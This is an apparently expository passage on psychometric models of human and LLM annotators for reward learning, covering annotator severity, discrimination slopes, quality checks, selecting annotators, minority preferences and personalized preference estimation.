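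Comparisons have an advantage here because severity cancels, like the generous mood that Thurstone described. Suppose that annotator k sees a response with score r as having quality a(r − s), where a is the annotator's discrimination and s is their severity. A rating depends on both. In a comparison, the perceived difference is

a(r(A) − s) − a(r(B) − s) = a(r(A) − r(B))

For example, suppose response A has a score of 1.5 and response B a score of 2, and two annotators have the same discrimination but severities of 0 and 1. If the lenient annotator rates A and the severe one rates B, A gets 1.5 and B gets 1, so the worse response looks better. If either annotator compares the two responses directly, severity has no effect on the result, but discrimination still does.

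Left-right bias doesn't cancel, because it belongs to a position and not to the annotator's view of both responses. It adds a constant c to the log-odds:

log-odds of choosing the left response = a(r(left) − r(right)) + c

With c = 0.85, an annotator picks the left one of two equally good responses 70% of the time. Developers can randomize the sides so that neither response gains on average, but the bias still makes the answers less informative. If a = 1 and one response is a point better, the annotator picks it 86% of the time when it is on the left and 54% when it is on the right. The average is 70%, compared with 73% without the bias. A model that leaves out c would estimate this annotator's discrimination as 0.85 instead of 1.

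### A slope for each annotator

Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate observers' error rates and the unknown correct answers together. Crowd-BT, a 2013 model, applies this idea to pairwise comparisons. Each annotator has a fixed probability of reporting the Bradley-Terry preference rather than its opposite.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, give each annotator a slope instead. They wanted to improve public rankings of chatbots that use the Elo system from chess. Elo updates the scores after every vote, so the same votes in a different order can produce a different ranking. The new method fits all votes at once and assumes that annotator k prefers chatbot i to chatbot j with probability

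P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_k(R_i − R_j)))

where R_i and R_j are the chatbots' scores and a_k is the annotator's slope. This resembles the two-parameter logistic model, except that the discrimination belongs to the person and not to the question. If one chatbot is a point better, an annotator with a slope of 2 prefers it 88% of the time. With a slope of 1, the figure is 73%, and with a slope of 0 it is 50%. An annotator with a slope of −1 prefers the better chatbot only 27% of the time.

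Fitting adjusts the chatbots' scores and the annotators' slopes together. At each step, a chatbot's score moves according to the sum, over all the votes on it, of the annotator's slope times the difference between the actual vote and the predicted probability. For the same difference, a vote therefore counts twice as much from someone with a slope of 2 as from someone with a slope of 1, and it counts in reverse if the slope is negative. An annotator's slope rises when they vote for higher-scoring chatbots more often than predicted. Because those scores come from all the annotators' votes, a high slope means that someone agrees with the overall ranking.

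The method counts a tie as half a win for each side, so someone who calls every comparison a tie gets a slope of 0, the same as someone who picks at random.

The votes don't determine the scores and slopes completely. As in the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, adding a constant to every score changes nothing. In addition, for any number m other than zero,

a_k(R_i − R_j) = (a_k/m) × (mR_i − mR_j)

so doubling all the scores and halving all the slopes gives the same predictions. If m is −1, the ranking turns upside down and every slope changes sign, yet the model fits the votes equally well. The votes alone can't distinguish a group that mostly recognizes the better chatbot from one that mostly picks the worse one.

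Liu and colleagues therefore require the slopes to sum to 1. This sets the scale and, assuming most annotators answer responsibly, rules out the reversed ranking. When they dropped this requirement and fitted the model from five random starting points, two runs gave one ranking and three gave its exact reverse.

### The evidence from Chatbot Arena

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, collected from 13,000 IP addresses between April and June 2023. They kept only annotators with at least 50 votes, which excluded about 87% of the conversations and left 4,321 votes by 42 annotators on 20 chatbots.

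Requiring 50 votes is sensible because slopes are hard to estimate. If two chatbots are one point apart and their scores are known, a vote from an annotator with a slope of 1 provides 0.197 of Fisher information about the slope. The standard error is 0.32 after 50 votes and 0.22 after 103, the average number in this sample. An error of 0.22 is small enough to distinguish this annotator from one who votes at random, but not from one with a slope of 0.8. Most visitors to a public site cast far too few votes to reach even that precision.

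The slopes improved predictions slightly. AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss (0.5 for guessing), was 0.749 for Elo, 0.750 for the new fitting method without slopes and 0.758 with them. The reported uncertainty of each figure is about 0.007, nearly as large as the gain.

Liu and colleagues also corrupted the votes of up to half of the annotators and tested whether the slopes could be used to identify them. They reversed some annotators' votes, turned others' into ties, and tried a "random" condition and a mixture of all three. Flagging everyone with a negative slope detected the corrupted annotators with an F1 score (which penalizes both misses and false alarms) of about 90%. A slightly higher threshold raised the score to as much as 95%.

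Real careless annotators would probably be harder to detect. In the "random" condition, a vote for A always changed to a tie or a vote for B. Such an annotator contradicts their real opinion and should get a negative slope. Someone who votes at random has a true slope of 0, so the estimate will be negative only about half the time.

### Severity in ratings

Many developers also collect ratings, in which severity matters. Psychometricians usually handle it with the many-facet Rasch model, which adds the rater to the Rasch formula. For two neighbouring scores on the scale, k − 1 and k,

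log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k

Here θ is the quality of the response, δ is the difficulty of the criterion, such as accuracy or coherence, ρ is the annotator's severity, and τ_k is the threshold for reaching score k. If an annotator with severity 0 is equally likely to give a response a 4 or a 5, an annotator with severity 1 who gives it one of these two scores will choose the 5 only 27% of the time.

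A model can separate an annotator's strictness from a chatbot's quality only if the annotators' work overlaps. If one annotator rates only chatbot X and another rates only chatbot Y, low ratings for Y could mean that Y is worse or that its annotator is stricter.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied the model to news-summary ratings that OpenAI had collected from 15 trained annotators. They gave each annotator separate thresholds, which also show who avoids the ends of the scale. Three annotators were consistently lenient and three others were mostly severe. Rater 10, one of the severe annotators, also kept to the middle of the scale for many of the 19 sources of summaries.

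The adjustment changed the ranking of the systems. In the raw averages, a model trained on news summaries came ahead of the best model trained with human feedback. The human-feedback model was already ahead in an IRT model without annotator severity, so part of the change comes from how IRT treats the rating scale. Adding severity changed the ranking further. The researchers also fitted each system separately because a joint model couldn't be estimated, so comparing the systems assumes that each fit has the same zero point. Without an independent measure of quality, there is no way to tell whether the adjusted ranking is better.

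An annotator with only a few ratings may look extreme by chance. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) found this in MultiPref, where the annotators with the lowest estimated reliability had mostly labelled very few examples. A common remedy is shrinkage, which pulls uncertain estimates towards the average. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, uses it to adjust a reward model's scores to each person's ratings:

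person's rating = slope × reward-model score + offset + error

The offset captures how generous the person is, and the slope how strongly their ratings respond to quality. The final estimate of each is

w × person's own estimate + (1 − w) × population average, with w = T / (T + V)

where T is the variance of the true values across people and V is the squared standard error of the person's own estimate. Suppose the average slope is 10 and the true slopes have a standard deviation of 4. Someone with an estimated slope of 20 and a standard error of 4 gets a final value of 15. If the standard error is 8, the final value is 12.

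Raj tested this on 1,394 people in PRISM, who had rated responses from 0 to 100. The typical error in predicting new ratings was 25.5 points with one slope and offset for everyone, 23.7 with a separate slope and offset for each person, and 23.3 when shrinkage was added. Most of the 8.6% improvement came from fitting people separately.

With or without the adjustment, the reward model correctly predicted which of two responses a person preferred in 68.3% of cases. The adjustment can't change these predictions, because the offset cancels and a positive slope never changes which response scores higher. Raj also found that most of the gain in predicting ratings remained after shuffling the reward scores, which removed their information about quality. The method therefore mainly corrected for people's different baselines, which don't affect comparisons.

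### Language models as raters

Developers can fit the same models to language model judges. These judges differ greatly in severity, even when they rank responses about equally well. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges score 977 Portuguese exam essays from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient and the most severe judge differed by 219 points on average, although every judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 to 0.56 with human scores. Upgrading a judge to a newer version shifted its scores by up to 133 points. Averaging repeated scores from one judge made them more stable but no closer to human accuracy.

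Severity also depends on the instructions. In *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026), changing the scoring protocol moved the average scores from four language-model raters by 22 to 46 points out of 100. A severity estimate therefore applies to a particular version of a model with a particular prompt.

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) placed nine language models on a hate speech scale that earlier researchers had calibrated with 11,143 human annotators. All nine labelled comments as hateful more readily than the median human. The models answered ten questions about each comment. Reversing the order of the questions made most models less ready to label comments as hateful, and the effect was statistically significant for four. For GPT-OSS 120B, the reversal reduced the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring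 answers by 46%.

Sachdeva and Boudol also checked whether the answer options formed an ordered scale. "Strongly agree" should require a more hateful comment than "agree", but for the questions on dehumanization, violence and genocide the estimated thresholds were out of order. The models' ratings on the violence question still agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758, where 1 is perfect agreement. Annotators can therefore agree closely while using a rating scale in a way its designers didn't intend.

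Human and model raters also find different cases difficult. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted separate many-facet Rasch models to ratings from eight humans and 17 language models with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters. Both groups rated 1,600 news summaries on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The paper counted a case as hard if the actual ratings were far from those the Rasch model predicted.

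The rank correlation between people and language models was 0.37 for estimates of quality but only 0.09 for measures of difficulty. With only the three human experts and the seven larger language models, the correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but stayed at 0.09 for difficulty. Checking whether a summary was consistent with its source was much more often hard for the language models, while judging coherence was more often hard for people. A single ability score for a judge hides such differences, and the cases on which people disagree are a poor guide to where a language model needs checking. These were small models, so the results may not hold for the strongest judges.

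### A careful minority and a careless annotator

A low slope can mean that an annotator is careless or that they have unusual tastes. Suppose that three quarters of comparisons depend on accuracy, which everyone values, and one quarter on the level of detail. Most annotators like detailed answers, but Marta, who preferred the short answer about boiling an egg, likes brief ones. She reads carefully and picks the response she favours 90% of the time, so she agrees with the consensus on 90% of the accuracy comparisons but only 10% of those about detail, or 70% overall.

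Omar likes detail, as most people do, and is just as accurate as Marta when he reads the responses. But he reads them only half the time and otherwise picks at random, so he also agrees with the consensus 70% of the time. If the consensus scores of the two responses always differ by one point, both annotators get a slope of 0.85. Lena, who reads carefully and shares the majority's taste, gets a slope of 2.2.

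The fitted model then gives Marta's vote less than 40% of the weight of an equally surprising vote from Lena, even on comparisons about accuracy, which Marta judges just as well. Her slope is low partly because of the mix of comparisons in the dataset, and it would be 2.2 if every comparison were about accuracy. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their slope mainly captures discrimination and consistency with other annotators. They also suggest that platforms could pay annotators in proportion to it. Marta could then earn more by guessing what the majority likes than by answering honestly.

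*The Consensus Trap* (2026) broadens this criticism, arguing that common agreement statistics reward developers for removing people who disagree, which can silence minority views on questions such as whether a text is toxic. There also isn't always an obvious group of bad annotators to remove. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how inconsistently people answered related questions in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. Inconsistency varied gradually across annotators, with no gap between good and bad ones.

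### What quality checks can tell apart

Developers can check annotators by comparing their answers with an expert's, repeating questions, or including gold questions, which have known answers. The table shows the average result each check would give in the example. The expert is as careful as Lena and also likes detail.

| Check | Lena: careful, majority taste | Marta: careful, minority taste | Omar: careless, majority taste |
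|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the consensus | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Agreement with the expert | 82% | 66% | 66% |
| Same answer to a repeated question | 82% | 82% | 58% |
| Gold questions about accuracy | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| Gold questions about detail | 90% | 10% | 70% |

The expert can't distinguish Marta from Omar, but a developer can by repeating questions. If the developer repeats 50 comparisons and accepts anyone who gives the same answer as before on more than 35, the developer will misjudge each of them only about 3% of the time.

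Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, express the difference in two formulas. Let η be the share of comparisons that an annotator treats carefully. Then

agreement with an expert = (1 + cη) / 2

agreement with one's own earlier answer = (1 + (1 − δ)η) / 2

where c measures how strongly the annotator and the expert favour the same responses, and δ measures how unsteady a careful person's answers are. A low c makes a careful annotator look careless, whereas the second formula doesn't involve anyone else's taste. The paper also calculates how many answers an inspector would need to check even with the best possible test. The number was between 100 and 500 per annotator on three of four preference datasets, because most of their comparisons were close.

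Repeated questions work best when δ is small, which it probably isn't for close comparisons. The 68% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* implies that (1 − δ)η was roughly 0.36, so if everyone had been fully careful, δ would have been about 0.64. A developer should therefore repeat comparisons that are fairly clear, or compare annotators only on the same repeated questions. Otherwise, people who get close comparisons will look careless.

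Consistency also doesn't prove that someone is reading the responses. An annotator who always picks the left response will be perfectly consistent unless the developer swaps the sides when repeating a comparison, and one who always picks the longer response will be consistent even with the swap.

Gold questions can catch both habits if the correct answer is sometimes on the right and sometimes the shorter one. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that these questions should have nearly certain answers and look like ordinary comparisons. They take the comparisons a reward model is most confident about as candidates and suggest that experts review them. In an experiment with 90 annotators, they compared such questions with obvious attention checks that told people which option to select. The gap in accuracy on ordinary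 questions between people who passed every check and people who failed at least one was larger with the gold questions.

However, a reward model's confidence may reflect the majority's taste. If the model gives a detailed answer a much higher score than a brief one, Marta will fail the question because she prefers brief answers. Gold questions about facts are safer, but they don't show how well someone judges style or tone.

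Obvious gold questions are also better at detecting inattention than at detecting weak discrimination. Suppose one response is five points better than the other. An annotator who reads everything but has a slope of 0.85 will pick it 99% of the time. Omar, who tosses a coin on half of the comparisons, will pick it only about 75% of the time. *Golden Questions* considers two models of effort, one in which the annotator sometimes answers at random and one with a slope in the Bradley-Terry formula. The second model uses the same formula as am-ELO but calls the slope commitment instead of ability. A developer therefore can't tell from a fitted slope whether an annotator needs more training or a better reason to pay attention.

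If developers know which groups disagree, they can estimate a separate answer for each group. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) did this for tasks in which annotators label single texts. Its model assumes that attentive members of a group give the same answer, and it estimates how often each annotator ignores the text. In simulations with an 80% majority and a 20% minority, traditional consensus models became less accurate about the minority's answers as the groups disagreed more often. NUTMEG recovered most of the answers for both groups, and its estimates of annotators' competence correlated with the true values at 0.81 on average, compared with 0.58 for a model that allows only one correct answer per text.

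NUTMEG needs many more annotations to recover the answers of small groups. With five annotations per text, it recovered 92% of the answers of a group that made up 30% of annotators. For a group of 10%, it would have needed more than 15 annotations per text to do as well. On real data, it helped predict politeness ratings but made no significant difference for offensiveness ratings.

It also requires the right groups, and demographic groups may not match people's tastes. When Raj compared the slopes and offsets of PRISM participants with six characteristics, including age, education and political orientation, only the relationship between gender and the offset remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8% of the variance.

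## Choosing which annotator to ask

Once a developer has estimated a slope for each annotator, they can use the slopes to help decide who should judge the next comparison. Researchers call this "teacher selection", because the annotators teach the reward model. They write an annotator's slope as β, which is unrelated to the β that sets the strength of the penalty in DPO.

### Why the sharpest annotator isn't always the best choice

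Let u be the difference between two responses' scores, r(A) − r(B). An annotator with slope β chooses A with probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−βu)). The slope plays the same part as a test question's discrimination, so the Fisher information about u is

I(u) = β²p(1 − p)

When the difference u is 0, p is 0.5 for every annotator, so a higher slope always increases the information. For any other u, a higher slope raises β² but also pushes p towards 0 or 1, which makes p(1 − p) smaller, and beyond some point the information falls.

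| Difference u | β = 1 | β = 2.4 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.44 | 6.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 1.02 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.001 |

The best slope is about 2.4 divided by the size of the difference. An annotator with that slope picks the better response 92% of the time.

When an annotator is almost certain to pick the better response, their answer reveals which response is better but little about how much better it is. Suppose a developer doesn't know whether A is one point better than B or one point worse. One answer from an annotator with a slope of 5 identifies the better response with 99% certainty, compared with 73% for a slope of 1. Now suppose the developer knows that A is better, but not whether by one point or two. In 100 comparisons with the same difference, the annotator with a slope of 5 would pick the better response about 99 times if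 the difference is one point and 100 times if it is two. The annotator with a slope of 1 would pick it about 73 times or 88 times, a gap that is much easier to detect.

This works only if an annotator's mistakes become rarer as the difference grows. Omar's don't, because he reads only half of his comparisons and answers the rest at random. At a difference of two points, the true information in his answer is about 0.001, since he does no better than careful Lena even on the comparisons he reads. The formula, however, gives 0.094 for Omar's fitted slope of 0.85 and 0.058 for Lena's slope of 2.2, so a developer who trusted the slopes would ask Omar.

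### Early work on teacher selection

Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, let an annotator's slope depend on the question, since a person may judge one subject well and another badly. They simulated four annotators with different areas of expertise and used their choices to train programs to balance a pole on a cart or make a simulated figure walk. Asking the annotator with the highest slope for each comparison, instead of a random annotator, raised the average final reward from 396 to 756 for balancing and from 259 to 890 for walking. Each condition had only five runs, and the balancing results varied so much that only the improvement in walking is clear.

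The selection used the true slopes, which a developer wouldn't know. Some comparisons also fell outside everyone's expertise because they combined behaviours from different areas. Comparing responses to different prompts could cause the same problem, since few people can judge both legal and medical answers.

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) chose annotators by how much their next answer should reduce the error in the estimated reward. The study simulated 21 annotators with known slopes from 0 to 4, who compared random pairs of restaurants that differed in cleanliness, spiciness and vegan options. Over 100 comparisons, this method estimated the three weights more accurately than always asking the annotator with the highest slope, asking a random one, or asking one with a slope of 1. The best slope to choose was high at first and fell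 as the estimates improved.

Chang and Ying advised the opposite for adaptive tests, saving the most discriminating questions for later. The two results are consistent because an adaptive test can match each question's difficulty to the person's ability. This keeps the difference between the two close to zero, where a steeper slope always helps. Barnett and colleagues didn't choose the pairs, so many of them had large differences. Once the reward model ranked a pair of restaurants correctly, only a less sharp annotator's answers could show how much better one was.

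*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) added a penalty for each answer and the option of not asking. In its main example, a program either recommends a conference to a student or asks one of three professors which of two kinds of paper is more relevant. The program earned more reward when it chose which professor to ask than when the professor was picked at random, in which case it usually failed to find the best conference.

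However, the professors' slopes were 0, 0.01 and 50, so two of the three answered almost at random, and real annotators are unlikely to differ this much. The paper notes that, under the formula, the professor with a slope of 0.01 can sometimes be more informative than the one with a slope of 50. But even 1,000 answers from the first professor would measure a difference with a standard error of about 6 points, and the relevance scores in the example are 8, 5 and 1.

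A developer who knows what each annotator charges can compare them by information per dollar. For a near-tie, an annotator with twice the slope provides four times the information and is worth up to four times the price. At a difference of one point, an expert with a slope of 2.4 provides only 2.2 times as much information as an annotator with a slope of 1, so the expert would be a poor buy at ten times the price.

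### Choosing the comparison and the annotator together

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, combine teacher selection with D-optimal selection of comparisons. They distinguish three models of annotators:

- All annotators have the same slope, as in the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.
- Each annotator has one slope for all subjects.
- Each annotator has a separate slope for each subject, such as law or music.

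Their method uses the version with separate slopes. All three assume that annotators share the same reward weights and differ only in how reliably they apply them.

At each step, the method estimates the weights from the answers so far, then scores every possible combination of a comparison and an annotator. The score is the D-optimal gain from before, with the annotator's slope included:

gain = log(1 + β²p(1 − p) xᵀΣx)

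The method asks the annotator in the highest-scoring combination, adds the answer to the data and repeats.

Suppose again that detail and friendliness both have a weight of about 0.69 and that Σ is the identity matrix. We can ask either an annotator with a slope of 1 or one with a slope of 3, and we can choose between two comparisons. In the first, A is two points higher than B on both features. In the second, A is one point more detailed and B is one point friendlier.

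| Comparison | Gain with β = 1 | Gain with β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A is better on both features, x = (2, 2) | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Each is better on one feature, x = (1, −1) | 0.41 | 1.70 |

The sharper annotator is much more useful for the trade-off between detail and friendliness but almost useless for the easy comparison. A developer who chooses annotators and comparisons separately could easily miss the best combination.

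Liu and colleagues proved that, as the number of answers grows, the joint method reaches the D-optimal design. The determinant of its information matrix is then at least as large as when a developer chooses only the comparisons or only the annotators and selects the other at random. The proof assumes known slopes and a reward that is linear in fixed features.

In the main simulation, 20 annotators with slopes between 0 and 2 in each of five subjects gave 1,000 answers about a reward with five weights. The average error of the estimated weights was 1.25 when the method chose comparisons and annotators jointly, 1.48 when it chose only the comparisons, 2.16 when it chose only the annotators, and 3.30 with random selection. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing good comparisons.

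Another simulation added errors to the slopes that the selection rule used, and performance stayed stable. But all the errors were positive, so the simulation doesn't show what happens when the estimates are too low for one group of people.

In the most realistic test, Liu and colleagues estimated the slopes from human choices in PRISM. They turned people's ratings into 42,306 comparisons, sorted the annotators into 14 groups and the prompts into 22 topics, and estimated a slope for each group on each topic, 308 in all. They then trained the last layer of a reward model on 5,000 selected comparisons. The table shows results for batches of 50, with accuracy averaged over three sets of AlpacaEval comparisons and six programming languages. The last column is the average human rating, out of 100, of the response that the reward model picked from two to four candidates.

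| What the method chooses | Accuracy on AlpacaEval | Accuracy on code | Rating of the picked response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison and annotator group | 87% | 59% | 69.7 |
| Annotator group only | 83% | 55% | 69.3 |
| Comparison only | 80% | 55% | 68.4 |
| Neither | 77% | 55% | 68.7 |

Joint selection did best on all three measures, but it raised the rating of the picked response by only one point, and by half a point with batches of 100. Random selection shouldn't depend on batch size, yet its rating rose from 68.7 to 69.3 between the two settings. That change is as large as joint selection's advantage with the larger batches.

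The test is also limited evidence about choosing people. Each comparison comes with only one person's choice, so the data don't show how a member of another group would have answered. The budget of 5,000 leaves out the labels needed to estimate the slopes. To set the scale, Liu and colleagues fixed every group's slope on one topic at 1. Fixing one group's slope would have been enough, and fixing all 14 assumes the groups judge that topic equally well.

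### Whose preferences count

If annotators share one set of preferences and differ only in noise, choosing among them affects only how precise the reward estimate is. If their preferences differ, the choice also changes whose preferences the reward model learns.

Suppose that 70% of annotators like detailed answers, 30% like brief ones, and everyone picks the response they favour 90% of the time. If the developer asks people at random, the detailed answer wins 66% of its comparisons with a brief one, and the Bradley-Terry model scores it 0.66 points higher. If the developer asks only the majority, the detailed answer wins 90% of the time and scores 2.20 points higher. The second estimate may have a small standard error, but it describes only the majority.

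Selecting by fitted slopes can cause this. Marta reads carefully but likes brief answers, so her fitted slope is 0.85, compared with Lena's 2.2. For any predicted difference below about 1.7 points, the formula gives Lena the higher score. The rule always picks the annotator with the highest score, so Marta would get none of these comparisons while Lena was available.

Separate slopes for each kind of question don't solve the problem. On questions of detail, Marta usually disagrees with the consensus, so her slope would be about −2.2. If the model allows only slopes of zero or more, as Liu and colleagues do, hers becomes zero, and the rule never selects her for the only kind of question on which she differs. If the model allows negative slopes, her choice of a brief answer counts as evidence for the long one.

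The theorem in Liu and colleagues' paper shows only that less consistent judges can reveal the size of a difference. They argue that it supports asking people from other fields, as well as lawyers, about legal answers. But the model assumes that everyone has the same values, so the theorem gives no reason to include people whose values differ.

Prices can also shift influence from people to language models. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) treats the choice between a person and a language model as part of annotator selection. If a language model judge costs one cent and a person costs one dollar, a judge with a slope of 0.2 provides more information per dollar than a person with a slope of 2.4 when the difference is one point. This calculation treats the judge's errors as random, so it ignores any systematic difference between the judge's choices and people's.

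In *Whose Preferences?* (2024), people compared how a content moderator should treat two sentences. Their answers varied with age, politics, education and LGBTQ+ identity, and models trained on different groups' answers differed in accuracy on the same test set. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that slopes could correlate with education or cultural background, which might lead a developer to ask some groups too rarely. They suggest auditing the slopes and adding fairness constraints on who gets asked, but don't test either.

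One such constraint is a quota, where the developer fixes each group's share of the answers and selects the most informative annotators within each group. But this selection may still favor the members of each group who are closest to the overall consensus.

Another remedy is to weight the answers afterwards. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) divides each group's share of the population by its share of the annotators and copies annotations in proportion to the result. If a group makes up 30% of the population but gave 10% of the answers, each of its answers counts three times. Weighting reduces precision, so 1,000 answers weighted this way are about as precise as 690 from a balanced sample. If the group gave only 1% of the answers, that figure falls to about 105, and if it gave none, weighting can't make up for the missing answers. A developer who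 plans to use weights should therefore assign some comparisons at random.

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) applies both ideas to preference data. One version keeps only the answers of a representative panel chosen by lottery. The other keeps everyone's answers and weights them by each person's chance of being chosen for the panel. Both versions work with answers people have already given, and neither uses information to decide whom to ask next.

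*Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (van der Meer, Falk and colleagues, 2024) is the closest test of protecting minority views when selecting annotators, though its annotators labelled single texts or conversations instead of comparing responses. One rule chose the available annotator whose past labels were least like the others'. On a dataset in which 172 people judged whether chatbot conversations were safe, this rule reduced the gap between the model's predictions and the labels of the worst-served tenth of annotators from 0.453 with random selection to 0.370, where 0 is a perfect match. But the model matched the overall distribution of labels less well, with that gap rising from 0.100 to 0.142. On two datasets with only three or four labels per text, the rule made little difference because there were few annotators to choose from.

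None of these studies tests quotas or weights together with information-based selection of annotators for comparisons of AI responses. A first check could repeat the PRISM experiment and report the reward model's accuracy separately for each of the 14 groups. If joint selection raised average accuracy but lowered it for the groups it rarely selected, the same data could show how much of that loss quotas prevent.

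## Measuring one person's preferences with few questions

A reward model meant for all users treats one user's preference for brief answers as error. When an assistant serves only that user, their taste is the latent trait to estimate, preferably from a handful of questions.

### Taste as a set of weights

A single number rarely describes a taste, so researchers use a factor model. This is a linear reward model in which everyone has their own weights. If f(A) lists the features of response A, such as how brief and how warm it is, and θ_i lists person i's weights, the reward is

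r_i(A) = θ_iᵀ f(A)

The log-odds that the person prefers A to B are therefore θ_iᵀ(f(A) − f(B)). The features f correspond to a calibrated question bank, because the developer estimates them from other people's choices and then keeps them fixed. A new user's answers only have to determine that user's weights θ_i.

Suppose the features are brevity and warmth. Earlier users were divided on brevity, but most liked a warm tone, so for a new user, Jonas, the developer starts with a brevity weight of 0 and a warmth weight of 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The developer has four pairs of responses that differ by two points on one or both features, and asks Jonas about the pair with the highest D-optimal gain.

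| Pair | Gain as the first question | Gain after Jonas picks the short answer | Gain after Jonas picks the long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short or long, equally warm | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Warm or cool, equally long | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Short and warm, or long and cool | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| Short and cool, or long and warm | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

The first question therefore compares a short answer with a long one. Jonas picks the short one, and his estimated brevity weight rises to 0.52. He now seems to like both brevity and warmth, so the best second question makes him choose between them by comparing a short, cool answer with a long, warm one. Comparing a short, warm answer with a long, cool one would reveal little, because his estimated chance of picking the short, warm answer is already 95%.

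If Jonas picks the short, cool answer, his estimated weights become 0.87 for brevity and 0.42 for warmth. If he picks the long, warm one, they become 0.37 and 1.28. Two choices still leave a lot of uncertainty. In the first case, the standard errors are 0.72 and 0.81, down from 1 at the start.

The developer can adapt the questions this way because of what they know about other people. If earlier users had been divided on warmth too, the last two pairs would be equally good second questions whatever Jonas answered first. Correlations between tastes also help. If the two weights had a correlation of −0.6 among earlier users, picking the short answer would lower Jonas's estimated warmth weight from 1 to 0.69 before he had answered any question about warmth.

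### Forced-choice tests of personality

Personnel testers have long measured several traits at once by having people choose between two options. A job applicant asked to rate the statement "I finish my work on time" has an obvious reason to agree with it. In a forced-choice test, the applicant instead reads two equally flattering statements, such as that one and "I stay calm under pressure", and picks the one that describes them better.

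Counting the choices gives misleading scores. If 20 questions each ask an applicant to choose between a statement about punctuality and one about calmness, the two scores always add up to 20. An applicant who is high in both traits and one who is low in both may each score 10 and 10. IRT models can tell these applicants apart if the statements differ in how strongly they reflect a trait or in the level of the trait they describe.

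Stark, Chernyshenko and Drasgow (2005), in *An IRT Approach to Constructing and Scoring Pairwise Preference Items*, proposed one such model, the multi-unidimensional pairwise-preference model. It starts from the probabilities p_s and p_t that the person would agree with statements s and t if each stood alone. The probability of choosing s is then

P(s over t) = p_s(1 − p_t) / [p_s(1 − p_t) + (1 − p_s)p_t]

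This is the probability of agreeing with s and not t, given that the person agrees with exactly one of them. Andrich used the same step to derive the Bradley-Terry formula from test questions. If someone would agree with s 80% of the time and with t 60% of the time, they choose s over t 73% of the time. Some questions pair two statements about the same trait, which helps anchor that trait's scale. In simulations, the parameter estimates were accurate even when only about 15% of the pairs shared a trait.

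Brown and Maydeu-Olivares published an alternative, Thurstonian IRT, in 2011. In this model, each statement has a utility for the person, which depends on a trait and a random error, and the person ranks the statements by utility. The model can therefore use blocks of more than two statements. Ranking four statements provides six pairwise comparisons, while naming only the most and least fitting provides five. An annotator who ranks four AI responses likewise provides six comparisons.

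The largest adaptive test of this kind is the US military's Tailored Adaptive Personality Assessment System (TAPAS). More than two million applicants for enlistment have taken it, according to *Tailored Adaptive Personality Assessment System (TAPAS) Pre-Implementation Documentation* (Drasgow, Chernyshenko and colleagues, 2023). It measures narrow components of the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each question offers two statements, which the computer draws from large calibrated pools and matches for social desirability.

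These tests are much longer than an AI user would accept. *Army Adds New Test for Incoming Soldiers*, an article from the Association of the United States Army, describes a version with 120 questions, and Drasgow and colleagues document versions with 133 and 176. If a 120-question test covers 15 traits, each trait appears in about 16 questions.

In *Adaptive Testing with Multidimensional Pairwise Preference Items*, Stark, Chernyshenko and colleagues (2012) simulated tests of up to 25 traits and found that choosing the pairs adaptively improved accuracy by about as much as it does in ordinary single-trait tests. They also gave a 15-trait version to real people, whose scores correlated with one another as expected. Drasgow and colleagues report stronger evidence, based on behaviour, that an early 12-trait version substantially improved predictions of which recruits would leave the Army within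 six months.

### When there is a best amount

The example with Jonas uses a dominance model, so a positive weight on brevity means a shorter answer is always better. But each person may have an ideal length, as with sugar in coffee. The psychologist Clyde Coombs described such preferences as a scale folded at the person's ideal point, so recovering the scale from people's rankings became known as "unfolding". *A Probabilistic IRT Model for Unfolding Preference Data* (Andrich, 1989) turned this idea into an IRT model for paired comparisons. TAPAS uses the generalized graded unfolding model (GGUM), in which people are most likely to agree with a statement that describes their own level of a trait.

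Answer length illustrates why the distinction matters. Suppose a user, Sofia, likes answers of about 300 words. The appeal of an answer to her is −½(L − 3)², where L is its length in hundreds of words. A developer fits a dominance model with a single weight on length, using either all three pairs in the table equally often or only the first pair.

| Pair | Sofia picks the first answer | Predicted after fitting all three pairs | Predicted after fitting only the first pair |
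|---|---|---|---|
| 300 words or 100 words | 88% | 50% | 88% |
| 300 words or 500 words | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| 500 words or 100 words | 50% | 50% | 98% |

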